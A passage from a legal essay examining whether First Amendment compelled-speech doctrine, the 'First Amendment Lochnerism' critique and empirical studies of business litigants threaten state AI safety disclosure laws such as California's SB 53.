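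That advice needs qualifying for disclosure laws, because neither decision was about requiring a company to say something. The Texas statute had also required the websites to post health warnings, including that pornography may be addictive, but the federal appeals court blocked the warnings because their claims were too contested to qualify under *Zauderer*. The Supreme Court did not review that part of the ruling, so the websites had to check ages but did not have to post the warnings.

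### The rulings of 2026

In March 2026 the Court returned to professional speech in *Chiles v. Salazar*. Colorado prohibited licensed counselors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counselor who only talks with her clients, argued that the law let her encourage a client's gender transition but not help a client who wanted to avoid one. The lower courts had treated therapy as conduct and upheld the law under the most lenient standard of review.

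Eight justices disagreed. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that a state cannot turn speech into conduct by calling it a treatment, and that Colorado was allowing one viewpoint while suppressing another. The justices sent the case back for the lower courts to apply strict scrutiny, though SCOTUSblog reported that they had strongly hinted the ban would fail. Colorado had argued that states have long regulated substandard medical care, but Gorsuch demanded historical evidence of much more specific rules. He noted that the first state licensing bill for counselors appears to date only from 1976.

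*Chiles* was a censorship case, but Gorsuch also discussed disclosure laws. He repeated that courts generally apply "less searching review" to laws requiring only factual, noncontroversial information in commercial speech, and wrote that such laws have a long historical tradition. He did not limit this category to laws that prevent deception. Thomas joined the opinion. This is some evidence that the lenient test is safer than Thomas's remarks in *Moody* suggest, although nobody in *Chiles* had asked the justices to overrule it.

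Kagan's concurrence, which Justice Sonia Sotomayor joined, might help states more. She agreed that Colorado had discriminated by viewpoint, but thought a law that regulated content without taking sides would pose a harder question. She wrote that the Court has often relaxed its scrutiny of such laws when there was no real risk that officials were suppressing ideas. A state could argue that there is no such risk in requiring every large AI developer to report test results, whether reassuring or alarming. But only two justices signed the concurrence, and Gorsuch's opinion still describes strict scrutiny as the general rule for content-based laws.

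Two other speech rulings of 2026 have less to do with product disclosures. On April 29, the justices unanimously let associations go promptly to federal court to challenge state demands for confidential donor information, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Platkin*. The decision concerned which court may hear the claim. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the justices had struck down California's demand for charities' donor lists, so a duty to inform only the government can also raise a First Amendment problem. On June 30, in *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026), the Court voted six to three to remove limits on campaign fundraising, as Lucas (2026) reported in *Supreme Court Removes More Limits on Campaign Fundraising*. The plaintiffs had challenged limits on what parties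 spend in coordination with candidates.

### Disclosure cases the Court turned down

The Supreme Court has declined several chances to limit businesses' disclosure duties. Berkeley, California, required shops to warn cellphone buyers that carrying a phone in a pocket could expose them to more radiation than federal guidelines allow. Immediately after *NIFLA*, the Court told the Ninth Circuit to reconsider its approval of the warning. The Ninth Circuit approved it again in 2019, reasoning that a factual statement is not controversial merely because someone can connect it to a controversial issue. The Supreme Court then declined to hear the case. In 2024 it also declined to review a decision that graphic health warnings on cigarette packs satisfied *Zauderer*.

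When the Court agreed to review the Florida and Texas social media laws, it excluded the requirements to publish general information about moderation, which the lower courts had largely upheld. On May 18, 2026, it also turned down a drugmaker's claim that the federal price-negotiation program forced the company to express the government's views, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Novartis Pharmaceuticals Corp. v. Secretary of HHS*.

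When the Supreme Court declines to review a decision upholding a disclosure requirement, the requirement stays in force and broad readings of *Zauderer* stand in much of the country, though the Court has not ruled that the lower court was right. This frustrates the Washington Legal Foundation, which thinks the Court has strengthened First Amendment review mainly in cases about campaign money and abortion. It wants the Court to take a case about plainly commercial speech with no political element.

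An Oregon law on drug prices could provide that case. When a manufacturer raises certain prices, it must give the state a narrative explanation of "all major financial and nonfinancial factors" behind the decision, which the state generally publishes. A trial judge sided with the drugmakers in 2024, but the Ninth Circuit reversed in August 2025. Judge Lucy Koh found, in an opinion quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *Oregon Drug Pricing Transparency Law Remains In Effect*, that the state had a substantial interest in reducing the gap between what drug companies and buyers know.

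On June 22, 2026, the justices asked the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before the Court, whether they should take the case. Morgan (2026), in *Justices' "CVSG" Signals Interest in Drug Companies' Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech Law*, reads the request as a sign of interest. He writes for the Washington Legal Foundation and hopes Oregon loses, but he is right about this, since the Court receives thousands of petitions a year and makes such a request in only about a dozen.

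xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, filed a supporting brief in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day* (2026). Morgan summarizes its argument as a warning that, if Oregon wins, governments could demand any information they think consumers might find interesting. The case matters to xAI because the Oregon rule requires a company to explain a business decision, and California, New York and Illinois similarly require large AI developers to justify material changes to their safety frameworks.

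### Which change matters for disclosure duties

The broader definition of speech makes little difference to written safety reports, which were speech under any definition, but it matters more for raw data. A state that wants to know how much computing power a developer used might once have argued that the figure was a business record rather than speech. *Sorrell* makes that argument harder but doesn't rule it out. *Chiles* also makes it risky to defend a reporting requirement as a regulation of conduct, unless the report actually supports a separate rule about what the company may do.

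The broad definition of a content-based rule matters less than its prominence suggests, because a law telling a company what to report is almost inherently content-based. Thomas cited a 1988 decision about professional fundraisers for that point in *NIFLA*. *Reed* mainly makes the consequence more severe, because a disclosure requirement that fits no exception now faces strict scrutiny from the start. *TikTok* and *Paxton* offer limited help to a state defending a reporting duty. The government won *TikTok* because its concern about data collection did not depend on what anyone posted. Texas won *Paxton* even though its law singled out sexual content, because minors have no right to see material that is obscene for them and the justices considered the burden on adults incidental. Neither argument fits a reporting duty well, because a duty to publish a report burdens speech directly.

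Since *NIFLA* narrowed *Zauderer*, a state defending a disclosure law has to show that the information concerns the company's own product, that it is factual and uncontroversial, and that the harm is more than hypothetical. A developer's release dates and test scores should meet the first two requirements fairly easily. A statement that its model might cause a catastrophe also concerns its own product but is harder to call factual or uncontroversial. *NIFLA* did not settle whether the state must also be trying to prevent deception. Thomas wrote that the Court "need not decide what type of state interest is sufficient", so lower courts still have to answer that question.

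## The argument that business speech claims revive Lochner

Critics accuse courts of reviving *Lochner v. New York* (1905) through free-speech law, which they call First Amendment Lochnerism. If they are right, AI disclosure laws are a small part of what is at stake, because laws requiring food labels, drug warnings and securities filings also compel companies to speak.

### What Lochner held

New York had barred bakery employees from working more than 60 hours a week. The Supreme Court struck down the limit, five to four, because it interfered with the freedom of employers and workers to set their own terms. The majority found that freedom in the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states to take away a person's liberty without due process of law. As Lakier (2020) recounts in *The First Amendment's Real Lochner Problem*, Justice Rufus Peckham accepted that a state could limit contracts to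 protect health or safety, but he did not think baking was unhealthy enough to justify the limit, or that tired bakers endangered the public. He also thought bakers were as intelligent as other workers and could look after themselves.

Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes dissented. He thought that because Americans hold "fundamentally differing views", judges should let a majority turn its opinions into law unless any reasonable person would have to admit that the law violated the country's basic principles. Other critics pointed out that the Constitution never mentions freedom of contract. The legal scholar Roscoe Pound thought the justices had treated workers and employers as equals when in practice they were not.

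The Court gave up the doctrine in the late 1930s. In *West Coast Hotel v. Parrish* (1937), it upheld a minimum wage for women and wrote, "The Constitution does not speak of freedom of contract." A year later, in *United States v. Carolene Products*, the justices said they would uphold laws on ordinary commercial transactions if legislators could have had any rational basis for them. They suggested looking harder at laws that seemed to violate a right listed in the Constitution, distort the political process or target minorities, and soon made this a settled rule. A duty to publish business information both regulates commerce and dictates speech. Much of the argument about First Amendment Lochnerism is about which of those features should decide how closely judges examine the law.

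### What critics mean by the comparison

Kessler and Pozen (2018), in *The Search for an Egalitarian First Amendment*, describe critics' core claim that federal courts, in the *Lochner* era and today, have used a few individual rights to protect the economically powerful from laws meant to help everyone else. They concede that it is "probably a stretch" to say that speech law entrenches inequality as directly as *Lochner*-era doctrine did. They also cite historians who find that judges in that era upheld the vast majority of economic regulations. That finding makes the comparison less alarming but easier to defend, since courts could repeat *Lochner* by blocking a few important laws while leaving most regulation alone.

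*The Early Years of First Amendment Lochnerism* (Kessler 2016) shows that the worry is also much older than today's Court. According to Kessler, Justice Jackson, who wrote *Barnette*, was among those who warned in the 1940s that some First Amendment rulings were repeating the mistakes of liberty of contract. The modern version began after the Court first protected advertising in 1976. William Rehnquist, the only dissenter in that case, wrote four years later in *Central Hudson* that his colleagues were returning to the "bygone era" of *Lochner*. He was a conservative, so the complaint has not always come from the left. Disclosure rules multiplied after both warnings, which is a reason to be cautious about predictions that regulation will collapse, but both warnings came before *Sorrell*, *Reed* and *NIFLA*.

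### The argument step by step

The current version has four steps:

1. **Nearly all regulation touches communication.** Kagan wrote in her *Janus* dissent that "speech is everywhere". Shanor (2016), in *The New Lochner*, develops the point at length.
2. **Governments increasingly regulate by requiring information.** Shanor traces this shift in federal and state policy since the 1980s. Kessler and Pozen add that business itself now consists more and more of creating and exchanging data.
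3. **Courts apply heightened review to information duties.** Breyer warned in his *NIFLA* dissent that they could, because virtually every disclosure law requires a particular message and so might count as content-based.
4. **Judges therefore end up second-guessing economic policy.** Breyer had already feared this in *Sorrell*, where he borrowed Rehnquist's line about a bygone era. Kagan thought the *Janus* majority's approach "unleashes judges, now and in the future, to intervene in economic and regulatory policy". Post and Shanor (2015), in *Adam Smith's First Amendment*, describe plaintiffs trying to turn the First Amendment into an "engine of constitutional deregulation".

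The claim that regulation affects communication is mostly conceptual. Whether duties to provide information have grown, and how strictly courts review them, are empirical questions. Researchers can count the policies that judges block, and some have counted how often businesses bring and win speech cases, but the argument's conclusion that the result is a mistake also depends on a view about the proper role of judges.

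The best-known dissents are in *Sorrell* and *Janus*, but Breyer's dissent in *NIFLA* matters more here because it is the only one of the three about a disclosure duty that the Court had struck down.

### Speech in almost everything

Shanor points out that people need words to buy a car, board a plane or rob a bank. Fraud and price-fixing consist largely of talking, and tax returns consist of writing. A free-speech claim could therefore in principle reach almost anything a government regulates, while liberty of contract could reach only agreements. For this reason, she thinks the First Amendment has more deregulatory potential than *Lochner* did.

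Businesses have used speech claims to challenge licensing rules, with different results in two 2014 cases. Ohio required a license from anyone who advertised a willingness to buy precious metals. Coin dealers argued that the rule punished speech, since a dealer who didn't advertise needed no license. A trial judge thought they would probably win, but the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, treated the license as ordinary economic regulation and rejected the claim. In Washington, D.C., the federal appeals court struck down a licensing requirement for tour guides, partly because their work consists of speaking.

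Shanor is right that lawyers can find speech nearly anywhere, but that doesn't mean judges will protect all of it. A surgeon who wrongly advises an amputation has only spoken, yet she would not think of citing the First Amendment in a malpractice suit. Courts have always left a great deal of speech outside the First Amendment's coverage, meaning that the Amendment does not apply to it at all.

Shanor herself considers it "highly unlikely" that judges will accept full deregulation. She expects companies to use the First Amendment against particularly controversial rules. This prediction is more modest than her article's title suggests, and more plausible. It should worry legislators who write AI safety laws more than tax authorities, because AI laws are recent and companies still dispute the need for them.

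### Why milder rules are easier to attack

Shanor observes that a mild regulation can be easier to challenge on speech grounds than a strict one, because the mild one works through words. If a government that wants people to smoke less banned cigarettes, tobacco companies would have no obvious speech claim. If it allowed sales but required a warning on the pack, they would have one.

American governments have come to prefer milder regulation, such as disclosure rules. In a 1993 order, President Clinton told agencies to consider alternatives to direct regulation, such as giving the public information. President Obama's version specifically mentioned warnings and disclosure requirements. Congress has also used disclosure where a ban was impractical. It could not easily end the war in the Congo, so it made companies report on their minerals, hoping that bad publicity would cut off money to armed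 groups.

Business helped create this preference for disclosure over direct regulation. Congress has required health warnings on cigarettes since 1966, but it did not authorize the Food and Drug Administration to regulate tobacco directly until 2009. In between, the industry fought direct regulation and sometimes compromised on warnings. It later challenged new warnings as compelled speech.

California made a similar shift with AI. SB 1047's ban on dangerous releases would have largely regulated conduct, while SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish information. SB 53 therefore demands less of developers but gives them more to challenge under the First Amendment.

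The paradox is less strange if the First Amendment protects speech rather than business freedom in general. A ban may cost a company far more than a warning, but it doesn't make the company say anything. Shanor also accepts that information rules can raise their own concern. They work by influencing what people think, sometimes through habits and biases people don't notice, and this resembles the official control of thought that free-speech law exists to prevent.

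Businesses might also regret winning these cases. Chen (2022), in *Compelled Speech and the Regulatory State*, argues that if courts strike down disclosure duties, states may turn to direct rules that restrict companies as much or more. That assumes legislators can get direct rules enacted. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, so a successful challenge to SB 53 might leave the state with no safety law for frontier models instead of a stricter one.

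### How strictly courts review disclosure duties

The claim that courts apply heightened review is the weakest step in the argument. Many compelled disclosures qualify for Zauderer review, which Shanor describes as close to the rational-basis test that replaced *Lochner*. She ranks limits on speech as more likely than disclosure duties to conflict with the First Amendment. In practice, courts also do not apply strict scrutiny to every content-based law. *Content Under Pressure* (2022), an analysis of free-speech cases, finds that such laws remain acceptable in many situations and argues that the core rule is a narrower one against punishing people for their viewpoints.

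But Shanor wrote two years before *NIFLA*. Chen, who wrote after it, had been reluctant to join the critics, partly because some of the rulings they attacked could also support broader protection for more traditional kinds of speech. The recent compelled-speech decisions trouble him much more, and he thinks they could undermine the whole regulatory state if taken to their logical extreme. He still cites Enrique Armijo's *Faint-Hearted First Amendment Lochnerism* (2020) as a different perspective.

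### Chen's regress

Since *NIFLA*, a company can escape *Zauderer* review by showing that a required statement is not "uncontroversial". Chen asks what could make a true statement of fact controversial, and he thinks the likely answers would let companies avoid almost any disclosure duty.

People might dispute whether the statement is true, just as Americans dispute who won the 2020 presidential election and whether human activity is warming the climate. If denial were enough to defeat a disclosure duty, a company could escape the duty by denying the fact.

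Alternatively, the statement might concern a controversial subject. This seems to be what mattered in *NIFLA*, where the pregnancy centers objected to California's policy of offering free or low-cost abortions but never denied that the state offered them. Chen sees no obvious limit once that kind of objection counts. A candy maker may accept the calorie count on its label but deny that the government has any business requiring it. That disagreement reflects a larger one about what government should do, and some Americans reject government altogether. Chen cites a 2020 survey in which 80% of Americans trusted the federal government to do what is right only some of the time or never. If a dispute about the government's role makes a required fact controversial, then every required fact is controversial, and someone who opposes income tax could object to reporting his income.

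This would be absurd, as Chen intends, but it depends on judges treating opposition to a rule as controversy about a fact. Some have refused, as the Ninth Circuit did when it upheld Berkeley's cellphone notice for a second time, after *NIFLA*. The *NIFLA* majority also said it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings, although Chen complains that it never explained why those warnings are safe from challenge. His regress is more convincing as a criticism of the word "uncontroversial" than as a forecast of what courts will do. The word can still undermine disclosure laws in less extreme cases, where the subject really does divide people, as the danger of advanced AI may.

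Chen would remove the word from the test. Under his default rule, a duty to state facts is constitutional if it meets three conditions:

- The facts are objectively true.
- The disclosure is reasonable in content and scope.
- Publishing the facts advances a legitimate state interest.

He would also apply this rule outside commercial speech. That would help states defend AI safety reports, because they would no longer have to persuade a court that a report is commercial speech.

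The rule has exceptions. Courts should look more closely at duties imposed on political or religious speech, at duties so heavy that they drown out the speaker, and at signs of bad faith. For example, a law might make animal-rights groups post accurate information about the nutritional value of meat. That information would have nothing to do with the groups' work, and the law's likely purpose would be to undermine their message. Chen also concedes that required wording can characterize facts so strongly that it needs closer review.

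He thinks ordinary factual disclosures do companies little harm, because they can publish their own views alongside the required statement. The government can also label the statement as its own, as San Francisco did in a health warning about sugary drinks. This answer suits a short official warning better than an AI risk assessment, which the developer has to write itself and can't attribute to the state. The condition that facts be objectively true works well for a release date but poorly for a forecast of what a model might do.

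### Whether it is the same mistake

Defenders of the Court reply, as Justice Kennedy did in *Sorrell*, that the Constitution expressly protects free speech but doesn't mention liberty of contract. That fully answers the complaint that judges are inventing a right. It also fits the approach that replaced *Lochner*, since the Court in *Carolene Products* reserved closer review for rights listed in the text.

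Shanor replies that the text sets few practical limits, because speech is part of nearly everything people do. She adds that the text lets judges condemn *Lochner* while protecting similar business interests. The First Amendment forbids abridging "the freedom of speech", which nobody thinks includes fraud or perjury, but those words alone don't settle whether it includes a right to withhold test results. Judges have to decide that on other grounds, and they may rely on their own economic views, as Holmes feared.

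Some scholars defend protection for commercial speakers directly. Martin Redish argued in 1982 that free speech serves one basic value, which he called individual self-realization, and that courts therefore have no logical reason to rank political speech above other kinds. But he does not oppose every disclosure duty. In *Compelled Commercial Speech and the First Amendment* (2019), he argues that compulsion can cause many of the same harms as censorship, but recognizes that a compelled statement may give people information they need for political or private decisions. If commercial speech deserves protection because it helps people make choices, the same reason supports allowing some compelled disclosures.

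Lakier accepts that modern speech law resembles *Lochner*, but she thinks most critics misidentify the mistake. They follow Holmes and complain that judges defer too little to legislatures. She replies that advertising and corporate speech can shape public opinion, so judges who protect such speech also protect democratic debate, not only profits. She thinks courts defer too much in some areas, such as access to private property for speech.

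The real error, in her view, is the one Pound identified in 1909. The *Lochner* majority treated liberty as freedom from government alone and ignored employers' power over workers. Courts now treat free speech the same way, as the speaker's right to be left alone, and give little weight to listeners or to people who lack the money and property to be heard. Ferguson (2024) raises a related concern in *The Limits of Lochnerism*, that the usual critique, though it explains the threat to regulation well, can distract from the harm that decisions such as *303 Creative* do to vulnerable people.

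Under Lakier's account, judges should ask whether a disclosure law leaves the public better able to take part in debate, rather than defer to it as economic regulation, as the usual critique recommends. A duty to publish what an AI developer knows about its model could be well justified on that basis, because outsiders cannot easily learn it themselves. Confidential reports to a state office would be harder to justify, since the public never sees them. Lakier admits that her approach would make many free-speech cases that are now easy much harder to decide.

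## What studies of business litigants show

If courts are reviving *Lochner* through free-speech law, companies should be bringing more speech claims than before, winning more of them, and escaping more regulation as a result. Researchers have counted the claims and wins, but their counts conflict, and they have much less evidence about the effect on regulation.

### Who brings free-speech cases

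Coates (2015), in *Corporate Speech & the First Amendment*, collected 423 Supreme Court decisions on speech, press and assembly from 1946 to 2014. He recorded who won each case and whether it involved a business, an individual or another party, such as a government. Businesses took part in 26% of the cases (about 1.5 a year) before *Virginia Pharmacy*, the 1976 decision that first protected advertising, and 34% (about 2.2 a year) afterward. The total number of speech cases barely changed over the period, so the increase did not come from the Court hearing more of them.

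Coates, a critic of corporate speech rights, calls the shift toward business cases "recent but accelerating", but his Supreme Court figures don't show acceleration. The share of business cases was roughly 20% from the 1950s to the early 1970s, rose to about 40% by the late 1980s, and then stayed between 35% and 40%.

The Supreme Court picks its own cases, so its docket is a poor guide to how often companies sue. Federal appeals courts have much less choice, and Coates found 414 of their decisions that cited *Central Hudson*, the leading case on commercial speech. The number rose from 50 in 1980–84 to 79 in 2010–14. He made the same count for two other landmark rulings, one on illegally obtained evidence and one on abortion. Citations of those rulings surged at first and then fell, so the growth for *Central Hudson* isn't simply the usual pattern after a famous decision.

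Counting citations is a rough method, because a judge can cite *Central Hudson* in a case that has nothing to do with business. Coates looked more closely at 14 decisions from 2014. In nine, a business was suing a government. The plaintiffs included a medical referral service that wanted actors to play former customers in its advertisements, and funeral companies that wanted to use trade names. In two of the others, judges cited *Central Hudson* only by analogy.

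Epstein, Martin and Quinn (2018), in *6+ Decades of Freedom of Expression in the U.S. Supreme Court*, found no rise in business claims. They studied 338 free-expression cases from the Court's 1953 through 2017 terms and recorded whether the party claiming a violation was a business. Businesses brought 33% of the claims before *Virginia Pharmacy* and 30% afterward. Under Chief Justice John Roberts, who took office in 2005, they brought only five of 40.

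Part of the disagreement comes from where each series starts. Coates began in 1946 and found no business cases before the 1950s, which lowers his early average. The low figure for the Roberts Court also rests on a small docket of about three free-expression cases a term, compared with eight under Chief Justice Warren Burger in the 1970s and early 1980s. A company that can rely on an old precedent doesn't need a new Supreme Court ruling, so business cases could fall there while lawsuits rise elsewhere. The appeals-court count is better evidence that businesses sue more, and it supports Coates, but it ends in 2014.

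### Who wins them

The two studies also disagree about whether businesses win more often than they used to.

| | Coates | Epstein, Martin and Quinn |
|---|---|---|
| **Period** | 1946–2014 | 1953–2017 terms |
| **What counts as a business case** | A business is a party on either side | A business claims a violation of its rights |
| **Business win rate before *Virginia Pharmacy*** | 20% | 54% |
| **Business win rate after it** | 55% | 57% |
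| **Win rate of others before and after** | 41%, then 55% (individuals) | 72%, then 51% (everyone else) |

The researchers agree that businesses have won a little over half their cases since 1976, but they disagree about the earlier period. Coates's percentages imply about nine business wins in the three decades before *Virginia Pharmacy*, while Epstein, Martin and Quinn's imply 20. Different starting dates can't explain the gap, because the higher count covers fewer years. One possible reason is that Coates generally counted bookstores, cinemas and newspapers as businesses only if the case name showed that they were incorporated. Epstein, Martin and Quinn say they adapted his coding, but they don't explain the difference.

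Coates's stronger finding is that, before 1976, every business that persuaded the Supreme Court to strike down a law on free-speech grounds was in the business of expression. This finding doesn't depend on win rates. In 1952, for example, a film distributor defeated New York's power to refuse licenses to "sacrilegious" films. Later winners included pharmacies that wanted to advertise the drugs they prepared. Epstein, Martin and Quinn don't separate film companies from pharmacies, so their figures can't rule out this change. The change matters for disclosure laws because most companies that must report to the government are not in the business of expression.

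Businesses won four of their five speech claims in the Roberts Court up to 2018, a win rate of 80%, compared with 49% for everyone else. The difference is not statistically significant, and one fewer win would have cut the business rate to 60%. Epstein, Martin and Quinn call their findings on business "inconclusive at best".

A much larger study does show that the Roberts Court favors business, but it covers every area of law. *A Century of Business in the Supreme Court, 1920–2020* (Epstein and Gulati, 2022) examined 4,070 cases between a business and some other kind of party. Businesses won 41% of them over the century and 63% of the 273 that the Roberts Court decided, the highest rate under any chief justice in the period and the only one above half. The rate for the 2020 term alone was 83%, according to Axios' *The most pro-business Supreme Court ever* (2022).

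Those victories include cases on issues such as environmental rules and class actions, so they may have little to do with speech. Epstein and Gulati found that Democratic appointees on the Roberts Court also sided with business more than their predecessors had. The federal government supported business positions more often than in earlier eras, and companies hired a disproportionate share of the elite lawyers who specialize in Supreme Court cases. With these advantages, a company may win even if the justices' view of business has not changed.

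The justices' politics could also explain some business victories in speech cases. In *Do Justices Defend the Speech They Hate?*, Epstein, Parker and Segal analyzed 4,644 votes in 530 free-expression cases from the 1953 to 2014 terms. They labeled the speech in each case liberal or conservative and tested whether justices favored their own side. In challenges to liberal laws, they estimated that the most conservative justices had a 45% chance of protecting conservative speech and a 12% chance of protecting liberal speech. For the most liberal justices, the estimates were 52% for conservative speech and 92% for liberal speech. Challenges to conservative laws produced a similar pattern.

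The researchers classified commercial speech as conservative, alongside abortion protests and challenges to anti-discrimination laws. So a justice who votes for an advertiser may be responding to the politics of the claim rather than to the fact that a company brought it. But the published results don't report commercial speech separately, so they can't show how often this happens. The labels are also open to dispute. The researchers labeled one case conservative even though the Democratic, Republican and Libertarian parties had all joined the challenge. They got similar results when they classified speakers instead of messages, which makes it less likely that a few doubtful labels produced the pattern.

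In the most recent large count, *Intermediate Scrutiny as Proportionality Review in First Amendment Doctrine*, Valeska (2026) examined 434 appeals court decisions from 2006 to 2025 that applied intermediate scrutiny. People and companies claiming a speech violation won about 40% of the time, up from about 27% in an earlier study of 1983 to 2005. Valeska also found that judges increasingly ask governments for evidence and for reasons why a narrower rule wouldn't work. These findings support the claim that intermediate scrutiny has become harder for governments to pass, but they don't show that businesses in particular gained, because the sample includes protesters and public employees as well as advertisers.

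### Disclosure cases since *NIFLA*

None of these studies examines compelled disclosures separately, and nobody appears to have published a count of the lower-court disclosure cases decided since *NIFLA* in 2018. In 2015, Post noted a "growing number" of appeals decisions striking down commercial disclosures, but did not count them. Coates's small sample from 2014 included a trade group that defeated part of the rule on conflict minerals and another that failed to block country-of-origin labels on meat.

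Companies have since won some important disclosure cases, such as the 2024 challenge to California's reporting rules for social media, but have lost others they might have expected to win. In March 2024 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, upheld graphic warnings on cigarette packs under *Zauderer*. The law professor Rebecca Tushnet wrote in *5th Circuit allows image-based tobacco warnings* (2024) that she would have thought this result unlikely five years earlier, when suing in Texas would have been an easy choice for a tobacco company. The Ninth Circuit (2025) also ruled against the drugmakers in the Oregon pricing case, classifying the price reports as commercial speech because they contain economic information about particular products on the market.

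In both cases the companies won in the trial court but lost on appeal, so whether a study records two business victories or two defeats depends on which court's rulings it counts. The tobacco companies could still challenge the warnings under administrative law, so their defeat on free speech didn't guarantee that the warnings would appear.

### What a win rate leaves out

Companies and governments choose which disputes to take to court. Coates cites George Priest and Benjamin Klein's economic argument that parties tend to settle when they can predict the result. The disputes that reach judgment are then the uncertain ones, and each side wins about half of them whether the law favors business or not. A win rate of 55% fits that prediction, so it is weak evidence of how far the First Amendment protects companies.

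The theory assumes that both sides have similar stakes. Coates doubts that this always holds for business, because a large company or trade group can accept several losses while it works toward a favorable precedent. That strategy would lower its win rate in the short run but could still change the law.

In *The Compelled Commercial Speech Cases*, Wright (2020) argues that the company's interest in silence and the government's interest in disclosure are usually both modest, and that judges could as justifiably decide a typical case by flipping a coin. If the cases are that close, that is another reason to expect businesses to win about half of them.

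Readers can learn little about regulation as a whole from a win rate, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that American laws contain 100,000 separate disclosure duties, and that companies challenge 100 of them and win 60 times. Their win rate is 60%, but courts have struck down only 0.06% of the duties. If companies challenge 400 duties over the next decade and win 160 times, their win rate falls to 40%, yet courts strike down more than two and a half times as many duties as before.

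The studies don't give the total number of disclosure duties, because the researchers started from court decisions rather than statutes. Even with that total, they couldn't assume that judges would uphold every duty that no one has challenged. A company may comply because its lawyers expect to lose, or because filling in a form costs less than suing.

Win rates wouldn't have revealed the original *Lochner* era either. Under Chief Justice William Howard Taft, from 1921 to 1929, the Supreme Court struck down minimum-wage and child-labor laws. Yet Epstein and Gulati found that businesses won only 47% of their cases against other parties in those years, about the same as under Chief Justice William Rehnquist, long after the Court had stopped protecting liberty of contract. The Taft Court did great damage to economic regulation in a few important cases, while businesses lost many ordinary ones.

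### The effect on regulation

Counts of business litigants also leave out important cases that businesses didn't bring, such as *NIFLA* and *Janus*. A company fighting a disclosure duty can still cite *NIFLA* as easily as a case that a company won.

A business can also win in court but remove only part of a rule. In 2015 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reviewed a Federal Trade Commission order against POM Wonderful, which advertises its products' health benefits. The Commission wanted at least two randomized trials behind any unqualified claim, but the judges thought one good trial might be enough. Coates treats the ruling as a sign that judges can use any imperfection to strike down a regulation, but the ruling left the Commission free to demand scientific evidence. To measure the harm, researchers would have to find out whether consumers were worse off with one trial than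 with two.

Coates argues that legislators are unlikely to replace a law that a court strikes down, because many laws are compromises that they can't easily reach again. He is responding to judges, who sometimes suggest that a legislature can simply rewrite the law. His argument is plausible, especially for a divided Congress, but he doesn't count how many struck-down laws legislators replaced.

Lawmakers may also give up on a disclosure law before anyone sues. Suppose that legislators in the invented example respond to the first 60 defeats by abandoning plans for 500 similar duties. The rulings would then have prevented far more disclosure than they ended, but a count of cases would not include the abandoned plans. Researchers could look for this effect by comparing states in federal circuits that read *Zauderer* broadly with states in circuits that read it narrowly. They would still have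 to decide whether each abandoned law was a loss. Critics of business speech rights would probably say it was, but a legislature that drops an unconstitutional law is doing what the Constitution requires.

States have kept passing disclosure laws despite the threat of lawsuits. California, New York and Illinois all passed their AI safety laws after *NIFLA* and after the Ninth Circuit had blocked California's social media reporting rules. California's legislators loosened SB 53 before passing it, but counting court decisions cannot show whether they were worried about a First Amendment challenge.

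## Why routine regulatory reporting long escaped speech scrutiny

Laws requiring tax returns, securities filings and accident reports all compel people to state particular things in writing. Taken literally, *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015) would subject these laws to strict scrutiny, but hardly anyone has tested them. Norton (2023) notes in *What Twenty-First-Century Free Speech Law Means for Securities Regulation* that the federal securities laws have lasted since the 1930s with little First Amendment controversy, and that the Supreme Court has never squarely ruled on whether they are constitutional.

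Reports by AI developers might share this long immunity if there is a good legal reason for it, but a state can't count on the immunity if it is mostly an accident.

### Coverage and protection

A rule is within the First Amendment's coverage if the Amendment applies to it at all. Protection is a separate matter of how strongly the Amendment shields a speaker once it applies. Strict scrutiny, intermediate scrutiny and Zauderer review are all levels of protection. Perjury, for example, is outside the First Amendment's coverage, so judges don't ask whether a perjury law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, even though the law punishes a witness for what he said.

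Schauer (2004), in *The Boundaries of the First Amendment*, argues that most speech, like routine regulatory reporting, escapes First Amendment scrutiny. His examples include speech governed by antitrust law, securities regulation and most of the law of evidence. These rules never faced a demanding test, because the First Amendment "does not even show up in the analysis".

Schauer attributes the boundaries of First Amendment coverage to political, cultural, social and economic factors, often accidental ones, rather than to free-speech theory or legal doctrine. The Amendment has such prestige in America that people with many kinds of grievance try to turn them into speech claims, and he thinks the same factors largely determine which claims succeed. Shanor (2018), in *First Amendment Coverage*, likewise finds that neither courts nor scholars have produced a coherent theory of what the Amendment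 covers. On this view, securities filings could lose their immunity from speech scrutiny because companies and judges began to see them differently, even if neither the Constitution nor the filings changed.

In a later essay, *Out of Range*, Schauer accepts Lakier's point that obscenity, libel and other exceptions have attracted free-speech arguments for generations. Judges have therefore had to explain why they protect such speech less, or not at all. They have had to explain much less often why tax returns escape free-speech scrutiny, and their explanations differ.

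### Reporting as part of regulating conduct

One explanation is that a report may merely support a rule about conduct, as a truck driver's log supports a limit on working hours. Branum made this argument about renewable-power records.

The Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument in *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006). Congress required law schools to give military recruiters the same access to students as other employers, so a school that e-mailed students about other recruiters' visits also had to tell them when and where to meet the Army's. The justices acknowledged that this compelled schools to state facts, but upheld the requirement because the compelled speech was "plainly incidental" to the rule on access. In *The Law of Compelled Speech*, Volokh argues that any duty to serve the public depends on similar disclosures. For example, a state that makes innkeepers accept all guests must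 also be able to make them tell a guest which room is his. He thinks the principle covers only facts, so Congress probably could not have made the schools praise the Army's recruiters, even if they praised others.

This argument accounts for the driver's log but not for many other reports. A public company must tell investors how much money it lost, even though no rule limits its losses. A census form doesn't enforce a rule about how many people may live in a house. *NIFLA* also limited the argument, because the majority refused to treat the notice required in licensed clinics as a regulation of medicine, since it was not tied to any medical procedure.

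The argument that reporting supports a rule about conduct works better for some AI developers' duties than for others. A large developer must follow its own safety framework, so a report on whether it did so supports that rule. But the state laws set no maximum level of danger, so a state can't defend a required summary of catastrophic risk as support for such a limit.

### Securities law as a field of its own

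Judges have sometimes treated securities law as a special case. In 1978 the Supreme Court listed the exchange of information about securities among communications that governments regulate "without offending the First Amendment". A federal appeals court developed this passing remark ten years later in a case about a small magazine.

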